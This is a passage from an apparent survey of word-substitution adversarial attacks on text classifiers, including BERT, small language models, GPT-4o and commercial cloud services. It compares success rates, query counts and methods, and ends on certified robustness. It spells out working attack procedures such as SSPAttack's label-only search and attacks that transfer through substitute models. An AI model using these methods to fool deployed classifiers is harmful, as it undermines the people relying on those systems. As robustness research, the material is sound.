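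Singh and colleagues show several of BAE's mistakes on film reviews. BAE changed a "powerful" piece of film-making to a "short" one, "tears" to "greed", and "mr. shyamalan" to "love. shyamalan". On the same reviews, A2T, an attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, changed "powerful" to "emphatic", "tears" to "sobs", and "mr" to "mister". These replacements are closer in meaning to the originals, though "a emphatic" is ungrammatical.

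Maheshwary and colleagues combine a language model with counter-fitted word vectors. They give BERT the original sentence together with a copy in which the target word is hidden, so that it can use both the word and its context to suggest replacements. They then discard any candidate whose counter-fitted vector is too far from the original word's.

This combination did somewhat better than TextFooler against BERT classifiers. On IMDB, it reduced accuracy to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of words, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%. On short film reviews, the two attacks were close on both measures, but the combination's rate of added grammar errors was 0.7%, compared with 1.26% for TextFooler. In one review, TextFooler turned "a portrait of grace" into "a spitting of grace", while the combination produced "a sketch of beauty".

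Singh and colleagues' genetic attack uses context before it searches for neighbours. It hides the word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the counter-fitted vectors nearest to that estimate. It still confuses word senses. In a review that mentions "figures from the real-life story", meaning people, it replaced "figures" with "numerals".

None of these sources handles names well. Singh and colleagues found that all three of their attacks replaced proper nouns, for example by swapping "Melbourne" for another Australian city.

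### Whole-sentence paraphrase

A paraphrase attack generates a new sentence instead of editing the old one. An attacker can write the paraphrase with a language model or by back-translation, which means translating the text into another language and back. *destroR* tests both methods on classifiers for Bangla texts.

Paraphrase avoids the clumsiest errors of word substitution because the whole sentence can change to suit a new word. "The plot drags" can become "the story moves too slowly", which no single-word swap can produce. But the attacker has less control over what changes. A paraphrase may drop or add a detail, and it may keep a word that supports the correct label or replace it with one that supports it more strongly. The share of words changed is also no longer a useful measure of how much the attack alters the text's meaning, since a faithful paraphrase can change nearly all of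 them.

Ordinary rewording seems to be a weaker test than a targeted attack. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 16 groups of texts. As a baseline, a large language model paraphrased each text four times without feedback from Jev. In every group, a collection of attacks succeeded more often than the paraphrases, even after a check that the correct label had stayed the same.

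The comparison favours the attacks because a text counted as a success if any one attack in the collection worked, and at least one of them queried the model repeatedly to guide its search. An attacker who generated hundreds of paraphrases and kept the most damaging might do much better than one who made four blind attempts. *DecisionRobust* also found that Jev sometimes gave different answers to identical requests. With a model like that, some apparent successes are due to chance, so a fair test also has to repeat the unaltered text.

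### Several attacks on the same classifier

The table combines results from two recent studies of attacks on BERT. The IMDB results come from Enhos and colleagues. The results for short film reviews (MR) and news items (AG News) come from Singh and colleagues, with success rates calculated from the accuracy they report before and after each attack.

| Texts | Attack | Source of candidates | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
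| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | TextBugger | misspellings and GloVe | 91.9% | 7.4% | 0.96 | 735 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 99.0% | 14.1% | 0.95 | 107 |
| IMDB | PWWS | WordNet | 97.4% | 7.4% | 0.97 | 1,439 |
| IMDB | Zang's swarm | HowNet | 100.0% | 8.1% | 0.97 | 104,624 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 99.6% | 4.2% | 0.98 | 787 |
| IMDB | BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.3% | 3.0% | 0.97 | 805 |
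| MR | A2T | counter-fitted vectors | 29.1% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| MR | BAE | BERT, word hidden | 56.7% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| MR | Singh's genetic attack | vectors near the context | 76.8% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |
| AG News | A2T | counter-fitted vectors | 12.9% | 7.7% | 0.91 | 27 |
| AG News | BAE | BERT, word hidden | 14.3% | 7.3% | 0.93 | 123 |
| AG News | Singh's genetic attack | vectors near the context | 23.1% | 12.3% | 0.88 | 218 |

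The attacks on IMDB had different settings. TextBugger and BAE could try up to 50 candidates per word, and BERT-Attack up to 48, with at most 40% of the words changed. TextFooler required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its replacement. The swarm attack used 60 versions of each text and ran for 20 rounds. The two studies also measured similarity with different encoders, so scores of 0.95 on IMDB and 0.87 on MR don't mean that the IMDB texts are closer to their originals.

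Four of the six attacks on IMDB had similar success rates, all at least 97%, but they differed more in how many words they changed and how many queries they needed. BERT-Attack changed less than a third as many words as TextFooler, and the swarm attack needed over 100 times as many queries as BERT-Attack for a success rate 0.4 points higher.

BERT-Attack and BAE both take their candidates from BERT and can try nearly the same number of them, yet their success rates differ by 44 percentage points. The difference must come mostly from whether the original word is left in BERT's input and from the attacks' other filters. BAE's lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that language models are a poor source of candidates.

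BAE and A2T both found news items harder to attack than film reviews. BAE's success rate fell from 57% to 14%, and A2T's from 29% to 13%. But TextFooler flipped BERT's label for about 87% of news items in Jin and colleagues' tests. A2T and TextFooler get their candidates from the same kind of vectors, so that can't explain the gap between them. TextFooler changed 22% of the words, nearly three times as many as A2T. A2T needs few queries because it ranks words by their gradients, which takes no queries but requires white-box access.

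An attacker can also do most of the search for substitutions in advance. Enhos and colleagues used a modified TextFooler to build a dictionary of substitutions that had often flipped labels in earlier attacks, then applied the highest-scoring ones to new reviews. This succeeded 98.5% of the time with only 29 queries per review. When they built the dictionary on a similar model instead of the target, the success rate was 97.7% with 31 queries. Five English teachers gave the altered texts their original sentiment in about 96% of cases, but often described them as "clunky" or "unnatural".

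### One attack, four sets of results

Published figures for a single attack can vary as much as figures for different attacks. Four studies ran TextFooler on IMDB reviews. One of them, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), attacked RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on more text.

| Study | Target | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
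| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | BERT | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Mozes and colleagues | RoBERTa | 99.4% | 8.4% | 515 |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT | 99.1% | 8.7% | – |
| Enhos and colleagues | BERT | 99.0% | 14.1% | 107 |

The figure of 107 queries is hard to reconcile with how TextFooler works, because its word ranking alone takes over 200 queries on an average IMDB review. Either Enhos and colleagues left out the ranking queries or their reviews were much shorter. They also trained their classifier on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool. Mozes and colleagues averaged words and queries only over successful attacks that kept the sentiment, which leaves out the failed attacks that used the most queries.

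BERT-Attack has the same problem. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) reports 454 queries and a similarity of 0.86 for it on IMDB, while the table above gives 787 and 0.98. A new attack that needed 600 queries would look more or less efficient than BERT-Attack depending on which query count its developers used for comparison.

### Changing one component at a time

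Yoo and colleagues explain that such rankings fail because a new attack usually changes the candidates or filters as well as the search method, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by giving TextFooler and a genetic search the same constraints.

The fair test is to change one component and keep the rest. Zang and colleagues designed an experiment of this kind, crossing three sources of candidates with three search methods. Yoo and colleagues compared more search methods on each of three sets of candidates and filters:

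- neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, with a minimum word similarity
- words from HowNet with the same sememes
- synonyms from WordNet

All three sets had a part-of-speech filter. The first two also used BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using BERT's vectors, while the WordNet set used the Universal Sentence Encoder. These are the success rates against BERT on 500 short film reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets:

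| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in random order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) |
| Greedy, testing every word at each step | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
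| Genetic | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

With counter-fitted vectors, the best and worst search methods are less than five points apart because the filters leave few candidates to search. Greedy search tests every permitted substitution in its first step and used only 35 queries on reviews of about 20 words, so each word had fewer than two permitted substitutions on average. With HowNet, which leaves many more candidates, the gap grows to 34 points.

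Changing the candidates and filters has a larger effect. The same swarm search succeeds 21.8% of the time with counter-fitted vectors and 82.4% with HowNet. These rates don't show that HowNet is the better source, because its set has no limit on word similarity and Yoo and colleagues didn't ask people whether the altered reviews kept their meaning. The WordNet column also has a different sentence filter, so only comparisons within a column isolate a single component.

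Yoo and colleagues found that, with counter-fitted vectors, ranking words by deletion gave no advantage over random order. They let the random search continue through the whole text, and on a short review it soon reaches the important words. Jin and colleagues' random attack could change only a fixed share of the words, which may be why their results seem to contradict this finding. Ranking did help on longer Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, with 91.9% against 72.3% for random order.

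Text length also affects the number of queries. For a text of W words with T candidates each, the number grows with W·T for ranking methods and with W²·T for greedy search. On Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, greedy search used 3,668 queries and had a 93.2% success rate, while ranking by deletion used 364 and had a 91.9% success rate. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search or a swarm otherwise. The swarm needed about six times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2 points.

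A search can also undo unnecessary substitutions. Zhao and colleagues combined candidates from WordNet and HowNet, found a text that fooled BERT, and then restored the original words one at a time while searching for new substitutes for the rest. On short film reviews, this attack had a success rate of 93.4% and changed 9.6% of the words, compared with 14.5% for PWWS and 18.7% for TextFooler. The share of words changed therefore depends partly on restoring words afterwards, not just on the quality of the candidates.

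### Substitutions written by people

If algorithms produce poor substitutions because they don't understand the text, people should do better. Mozes and colleagues tested this with 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who altered 170 IMDB reviews one word at a time to fool RoBERTa. They could not add or delete words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw the classifier's new prediction and colours showing how strongly each word influenced it. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

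Four algorithms attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of each altered review without knowing the classifier's label.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Words changed | Queries | Reviews with added grammar errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 | 56.5% |
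| Faster version of Alzantot's attack | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 | 92.4% |
| Zang's swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough share of reviews for which each attacker fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. It is about 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE, 82% for the swarm and 92% for TextFooler. (These figures are approximate because Mozes and colleagues excluded reviews with a perfectly neutral average rating.)

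The low figure for people is surprising, since they knew what the reviews meant. The instructions seem to have made the task difficult. Workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could change words without preserving the meaning, and 80% when they could write a review from scratch. When they had to preserve the meaning, many may have gradually given it up to change the label. Researchers with experience in language processing succeeded even less often than the workers.

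One review originally complained about "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler changed it to "neatest" and the swarm changed it to "deepest". All three changes fooled RoBERTa, but raters still judged the reviews to be very negative, presumably because of the rest of the text. BAE's replacement was "liest", which looks like the end of a word such as "loveliest". BERT predicts word pieces as well as whole words, which may help explain why BAE added grammar errors to 92% of the reviews.

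Mozes and colleagues also compared how natural the altered reviews sounded. Among successful attacks that kept the sentiment, they found no significant difference between people and any of the four algorithms in how far naturalness ratings fell. The average drop on a five-point scale was 0.50 points for people and 0.67 for TextFooler.

They conclude that people's main advantage is efficiency, with 10.9 queries per success against hundreds or thousands. But that count leaves out the queries used to colour the words. Colouring an average IMDB review even once would add about 200 queries, bringing the total to about 210, much closer to BAE's average of 293.

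## Attacks that see only the label or change only one word

Most of the attacks described so far rely on the classifier's probabilities, which a public service may not reveal. An attacker who sees only the labels has to search differently.

### Why word rankings fail

TextFooler needs probabilities to rank words, because an attacker who sees only labels can detect the effect of a deletion only if it flips the label. In the earlier example, "A dull plot with clumsy acting", deleting "dull" flipped the label. Deleting "clumsy" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, but with labels alone "clumsy" would look as unimportant as "with". In a long review, usually no single deletion flips the label, so all the words get the same rank.

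Choosing a replacement is just as difficult. "Bland" lowered the probability to 0.71 and "boring" only to 0.93, but both leave the label negative.

An attacker who sees only the label usually starts from a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels, then moves it back towards the original. Each time the attacker restores one original word and queries the classifier, the label shows whether its replacement was needed to keep the text misclassified.

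### Working back from a random start

Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack* (2023), use this approach:

1. Replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with randomly chosen synonyms, and try new random choices until the label is wrong.
2. Restore each original word on its own and note which of these texts keep the wrong label. Then restore those words together, one at a time, for as long as the label stays wrong. Start with the word that brings the text closest to the original.
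3. For each remaining replacement, look for a synonym closer to the original word that still keeps the label wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the most similar adversarial text found.

With invented labels, the attack on the six-word review might go like this:

| Text | Label |
| --- | --- |
| A blunt story with ungainly performing | positive |
| A **dull** story with ungainly performing | negative |
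| A blunt **plot** with ungainly performing | positive |
| A blunt story with **clumsy** performing | negative |
| A blunt story with ungainly **acting** | positive |
| A blunt **plot** with ungainly **acting** | positive |
| A **bland** plot with ungainly acting | positive |
| A bland plot with **awkward** acting | positive |

The attacker restores "plot" and "acting", then finds closer synonyms for the other two words. This produces the same text as TextFooler, which started from the original and used the classifier's probabilities.

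Testing every synonym in step 3 would take many queries, so SSPAttack tries five at random and chooses an anchor from those that keep the label wrong. It then considers only synonyms that are more similar to the anchor than to the original word, starting with the one closest to the original. This assumes that words near a successful replacement will probably succeed too. The attack tends to begin with the words whose replacements are furthest from the originals in counter-fitted vectors.

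The table compares SSPAttack with two earlier label-only attacks on BERT. One, TextHoaxer, estimates a gradient in the space of word vectors, and the other is a genetic search. Each cell gives the average sentence similarity to the original and the share of words changed.

| Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | TextHoaxer | Genetic search | SSPAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 85.0% | 1.0% | 0.67, 11.9% | 0.65, 13.3% | 0.74, 10.6% |
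| AG News | 93.0% | 2.8% | 0.64, 15.4% | 0.69, 13.3% | 0.73, 10.1% |
| Yelp | 96.5% | 5.2% | 0.74, 9.4% | 0.78, 7.0% | 0.84, 5.3% |
| IMDB | 90.3% | 0.1% | 0.85, 4.9% | 0.87, 3.4% | 0.91, 2.5% |

All three attacks have the same after-attack accuracy because the random start determines it. An attacker who may replace every content word and keep trying new combinations will fool almost any classifier on almost any text. The near-zero accuracies are therefore little help in judging the attacks, which differ only in how much of the original text they recover.

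On short texts, these attacks recover rather little similarity to the original. SSPAttack's average similarity of 0.74 on MR is well below the 0.88 that TextFooler's released code requires for each replacement, although the two figures compare different stretches of text. In one of SSPAttack's examples, a film's "cardboard characters" became "cardboard distinctive". In another, the premise is about a person waterskiing, and the attack changed "a dog waterskiing" to "a pups waterskiing". BERT then predicted that the premise entails the changed sentence. The sentence is ungrammatical, but the prediction is still wrong because a puppy isn't a person.

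Liu and colleagues also attacked the commercial text-analysis services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 film reviews and up to 750 queries for each. SSPAttack's texts had an average similarity of 0.80 on Google's service and 0.84 on Alibaba's, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for TextHoaxer. The paper gives no success rate for either service.

### Finding the words that hold the label in place

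An attack with a random start uses up queries undoing unnecessary changes. *PivotAttack* instead starts from the original text and looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label the same even when the other words change. It then attacks the words in the pivot set.

To test a set S, the attacker keeps its words, hides a random selection of the others behind an unknown-word marker, and checks whether the label survives. Over many such texts z, the share that keep the label estimates

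p(S) = P(f(z) = f(x))

The attack searches for the smallest set of words S for which p(S) is at least 0.85, starting with no words and adding one at a time. In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but p(S) was still below 0.85. Keeping both "great" and "character" met the threshold, so these two words became the pivot set.

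Unlike deletion, this test works with labels alone, because an average over many yes-or-no answers behaves like a score. It also measures words in combination. But each average takes several queries, and there are many sets to compare. PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins. The attacker computes a confidence interval for each set and spends further queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart.

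The theory behind this procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's p(S) is within ε of the best available. But the experiments use δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.9, which guarantees only that p(S) is within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15. Since p(S) lies between 0 and 1, this bound is almost meaningless, and the procedure is in practice a heuristic.

The same δ makes the attack abandon texts readily. Before building a pivot set, it hides random words in five copies of the text and abandons the text if the label seems too stable. When the label stays the same in all N copies, the lower confidence bound on its stability is δ^(1/N). For five copies this is 0.97, but with the more conventional δ = 0.05 it would be only 0.55.

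For each pivot word, the attacker takes the word's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in counter-fitted embeddings and prefers the replacement that keeps the whole text most similar to the original. The paper mentions no minimum cosine similarity for these neighbours, which matters because Chiang and Lee found little more than one synonym among 30 such neighbours.

The main experiments allow 100 queries per text, and the search for pivot words may use up to 80 of them. If it uses all 80, the remaining 20 are too few to test all 50 candidates for even one word. The table compares success rates on 1,000 texts from each data set with those of the best of seven earlier label-only attacks. Yahoo is a set of questions and answers on ten topics, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

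| Texts | LSTM, PivotAttack | LSTM, best earlier attack | BERT, PivotAttack | BERT, best earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 16.8% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Yahoo | 42.3% | 41.9% | 39.7% | 39.0% |
| MR | 50.6% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 18.6% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 16.3% |
| SST-2 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 30.6% | 27.2% |

PivotAttack usually beats the earlier attacks, but often by less than a point, and a difference of 0.1 points on 1,000 texts is a single text. On BERT it ties once and loses once. The paper's claim that it consistently outperforms the earlier attacks is therefore too strong.

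The choice of pivot words also has a limited effect on the attack's success. When the attacker chose them at random, success against the LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR. This agrees with Yoo and colleagues' finding that ranking words hardly helps on short reviews with counter-fitted neighbours.

Hiding probabilities and allowing few queries together protect a classifier well on long texts. With probabilities and an average of 827 queries, TextFooler fooled BERT on about 93% of Yelp reviews, compared with 9.7% for PivotAttack. SSPAttack had similarly high success on Yelp, but it could begin by replacing most of a review, while PivotAttack limits the share of words changed.

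### Small language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text on request without training on labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the task. *PivotAttack* tested two small models, Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). The table shows accuracy before the attack, followed by the attack's success rate with 100 queries.

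| Target | Yelp | Yahoo | MR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 96.5%, 9.7% | 79.1%, 39.7% | 85.0%, 47.5% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 81.7%, 39.8% | 19.6%, 88.7% | 71.5%, 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 89.0%, 16.1% | 23.7%, 93.5% | 79.7%, 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3%, 3.9% | 64.0%, 46.2% | 97.0%, 32.1% |

The success rates are highest on Yahoo, but they are least informative there because the two zero-shot models were only 20% and 24% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten topics. A model that is nearly guessing will change its answer after almost any edit. The paper also doesn't make clear whether its success rates exclude texts that the model initially mislabelled.

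On sentiment classification, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 resisted the attack better than BERT did, while Gemma 3 was much easier to fool. A newer or larger model therefore isn't necessarily a safer classifier. Fine-tuning seems to help a lot. On MR, it lowered the attack's success rate against Qwen2.5 from 44.1% to 32.1%.

### Attacks through substitute models

An attacker can avoid most queries by running the search on substitute models and sending only the finished texts to the target. But Jin and colleagues found that texts altered to fool one classifier often fail to fool another.

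Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, try to improve transfer by fooling four substitutes at once. For a text x with correct label y, they compute

Σₙ wₙ · (Pₙ(y) − the highest Pₙ of any other label)

where Pₙ is the n-th substitute's probability and wₙ is its weight. A low value means that the substitutes lean towards a wrong label. No single set of weights suits every target, so the attack uses four sets chosen to differ from each other.

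For each set of weights, the attacker replaces words in rough order of importance, up to a distance of 0.20 from the original text. The attacker then undoes the least useful replacements until the distance is at most 0.15, the limit for the final text. Choosing which changes to drop after seeing them all together corrects some mistakes in the original ranking. Ten rounds with each set of weights give 40 texts. The attacker submits the ten most promising, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools the target.

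| Target | AG News, accuracy before | AG News, success rate | Yelp, accuracy before | Yelp, success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 81.6% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral, 2023) | 75.0% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, 2022) | 82.4% | 32.3% | 95.0% | 64.4% |

The three language models were harder to fool than BERT, perhaps because they differ more from the substitutes, which include two models closely related to BERT. The attack still fooled them on about two thirds of Yelp reviews. An earlier method that ran TextFooler on several substitutes fooled each of the three on at most 17% of the texts.

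In these tests, Liu and colleagues measure only how often the attacks succeed, not how similar the altered texts are to the originals or how people judge them. If the distance is the share of words changed, a limit of 0.15 allows about 20 replacements in a 133-word Yelp review. TextFooler changed a similar number of words per Yelp review, and readers were on average unsure whether the altered reviews kept their meaning.

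The step that picks the best ten texts contributes little. It ranks texts by how well they keep fooling the substitute models after a few more synonym swaps, but changing the number of swaps, even to zero, moved the success rate against BERT by less than a percentage point. Choosing the four sets of weights helped slightly more, raising the success rate on AG News from 57.3% with random weights to 58.8%.

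### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked two more capable OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). A language model can answer "happy" even when the permitted labels include "joy" but not "happy", which makes its answers awkward to use as training data for a substitute model.

They solve this by training the substitute on broader groups. They get the target's labels for 50 texts, turn each text and its label into a vector, and sort the vectors into three clusters. The substitute learns to predict a text's cluster. To attack a new text, they find the cluster furthest from it by cosine distance and replace the words whose deletion most raises that cluster's probability. They stop when the substitute's prediction changes or the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

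The tests used Emotion, which contains Twitter messages each labelled with one of six emotions, and SST5, which contains film-review sentences each graded on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

| Target | Emotion, one attempt | Emotion, five attempts | SST5, one attempt | SST5, five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 80.7% |

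GPT-4.1 changed its answer more often than the older GPT-4o in every column. Paraphrasing each text with GPT-4o before classification reduced the one-attempt success rate against GPT-4.1, but only to 36.0% on Emotion and 44.3% on SST5.

Several features of the test raise these figures. A change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success, even though a stronger synonym could justify it. A changed answer also counts when the first answer was wrong. Language models can also give different answers to the same request. If an unaltered text received a different label 5% of the time, five independent requests would produce at least one changed label 23% of the time. The paper reports no check of how often the labels of unaltered texts change when the request is repeated.

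Two rival attacks have exactly the same reported success rate, similarity and query count as each other against GPT-4.1 on both data sets, which looks like a copying error. Another rival, CE Attack, succeeded more often than a single attempt by the new method (60.3% on Emotion and 66.8% on SST5), but it needed about 15 queries per text.

None of these three studies tested a model newer than GPT-4.1, so they provide no figures for the leading models of 2026. The evidence on word-vector neighbours is even more limited. PivotAttack tested counter-fitted neighbours only on the two small models, and Wang and colleagues don't name the tool that supplied their synonyms.

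### Trying every neighbour at every position

PivotAttack's successful attacks on BERT changed an average of 1.0% of the words in Yelp reviews. At 133 words per review, that is 1.3 words, so many of these attacks must have changed only one word.

An attacker who plans to change only one word can test every possible swap. A text of n words with k neighbours each has n · k altered versions, which is 1,000 for a twenty-word review with 50 neighbours per word and 6,650 for a 133-word review. The attacker doesn't need to rank the words first and needs to see only the label the classifier gives each version. If no version changes the label, the attacker has also proved that no single swap using those neighbours can change it.

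Allowing a second change greatly increases the number of versions to check. The twenty-word review has 190 pairs of positions and 2,500 combinations of neighbours for each pair, or 475,000 versions. Proving that a classifier withstands many simultaneous changes therefore requires methods other than checking every version.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues checked how often existing attacks on BERT succeed after changing only one word in *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (2025). One of the attacks they ran, CLARE, uses words from a language model to replace words in the text or insert new ones.

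| Attack | AG News, success rate | AG News, successes with one change | MR, success rate | MR, successes with one change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

Multiplying the two columns for MR shows that TextFooler flipped about 36% of all the reviews with one word, and CLARE about 60%. Neither attack was designed to make only one change. The same words also worked repeatedly. Inserting "online" made the classifier misclassify many business stories as technology news.

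SP-Attack, Xu and colleagues' method, exploits this repetition. It first finds the words that flip the classifier's prediction on the most training texts, then tries those words in new texts, with limits on fluency and sentence similarity. The replacement can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, so SP-Attack isn't a nearest-neighbour attack.

### A measure of single-word robustness

The flip capability κ(w) of a word w is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when w replaces some word in them. The classifier's robustness ρ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position changes the label. The two are linked by

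ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over the vocabulary)

Many words may still be able to flip a text's label even when ρ is high. If ρ is 90% and the vocabulary has 30,000 words, an average of 3,000 different words can flip each text's label.

Computing ρ exactly would take far too long. For 10,000 texts of 30 words, the classifier would have to run on 10,000 · 30 · 30,000 altered texts, or 9 billion. Xu and colleagues instead hide each position in turn behind a mask token and compute the gradient at the mask. This gives a first-order estimate for every word in the vocabulary:

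log P(y) after inserting w ≈ log P(y) with the mask + gradient · (e_w − e_mask)

where e_w and e_mask are the vectors of the word and the mask. The estimate works like HotFlip's but starts from the mask instead of the original word. They test the most promising words on the real classifier and stop after a fixed number of failures in a row. They then try words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label. Since the search can miss successful swaps but never invents them, the true ρ is at most the value it finds.

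The measure ρ ignores meaning and fluency. Replacing "perfect" with "awful" should change the label, but the change counts against the classifier. Even an ideal classifier would score below 100%, so ρ is better for comparing two classifiers on the same texts than as a measure of safety. In one such comparison, Xu and colleagues retrained two classifiers on single-word adversarial examples, which raised ρ by 14.6% and 13.9% and lowered SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4% and 21.2%.

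A classifier's apparent vulnerability to a single-word change depends heavily on which words the attack may use. With its strict limit on cosine similarity, HotFlip succeeded on 2% of film-review sentences, compared with 93.5% for SP-Attack. The attacks had different targets, but SP-Attack could also choose from thousands of words, while a limit like HotFlip's leaves a handful.

### Neighbour swaps as a measuring tool

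The same swap can also be used outside attacks, to show which words a language model's answers depend on. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) develops such a test for people who must check a model they can only query, such as one that reviews contracts.

A single pair of answers isn't enough, because the model may word its answer differently each time. The test therefore compares two groups of answers, in these steps:

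1. Collect a set of answers Y to the original prompt. The default in the published code is 40.
2. Replace one token with a near neighbour and collect a second set, Y′.
3. Turn every answer into a vector and compute the energy distance, E = 2 · d(Y, Y′) − d(Y, Y) − d(Y′, Y′), where d is the average cosine distance between answers from the two sets.
4. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and compute E again. Do this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an E at least as large as the real one.

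If the answers differ by 0.30 on average between the two sets and by 0.20 within each, then E = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If swapping the token had no effect, the average differences between and within the sets would be about equal, and E would be close to zero.

The method is defined with nearest neighbours in a vector space, but Rauba and colleagues used synonyms from GPT-4 in their experiments. They found these better than neighbours from word2vec, an older set of word vectors. For "defendant", the synonyms were "accused", "respondent" and "litigant". With three synonyms per token and 40 answers per version of the prompt, a prompt of 50 different tokens requires about 6,000 answers.

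For a software contract, the words with the largest effects included "agreement" and "California", while "governed" had little effect. For a description of a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's advice is stable.

That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the test averages the p-values of a token's neighbours. If one of three swaps changes the answers drastically, with a p-value of 0.001, and the other two have no effect, with p-values of 0.5, the average is 0.33 and the test treats the token as harmless. The test therefore measures typical sensitivity and can miss a rare damaging swap, which is all an attacker needs.

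Rauba and colleagues also compared how seven models ranked the same words, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Random variation in the answers probably accounts for some of the disagreement. If the rest is real, the words that most affect one model's output often have little effect on another's, which would help explain why texts altered to fool a substitute model so often fail to fool the target.

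## Training and proving classifiers robust to neighbour substitution

An attacker's candidate sets define exactly which texts must keep their label, so a defender can use them too. A classifier is robust on a text if it gives the right label under every combination of permitted replacements. A proof can establish this, but a failed attack can't, because a better search might have succeeded.

For this to work, each word's set of allowed substitutes has to be fixed in advance. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses the eight counter-fitted neighbours from Alzantot's genetic attack but has to change the attack's rules. In the original attack, each replacement affects which others the language model allows, and the attacker can replace the same word repeatedly. The paper instead defines each set from the original text and lets each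 word change only once.

Testing every permitted text is impossible. If each of 100 words can be kept or replaced with one of eight neighbours, there are 9¹⁰⁰ texts, or about 10⁹⁵. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 10⁸⁶ seconds. For IMDB film reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ possible texts per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

### Adding up the worst cases

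Proving robustness for a very simple classifier takes a few additions. Suppose the classifier adds up one weight per word and labels a text negative if the total is below zero. In an invented review, only "terrible" and "funny" have nonzero weights, and only they have neighbours.

| Word | Weight | Weights of its neighbours | Highest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| terrible | −2.0 | −1.4, −2.3 | −1.4 |
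| funny | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total | −1.5 | | −0.5 |

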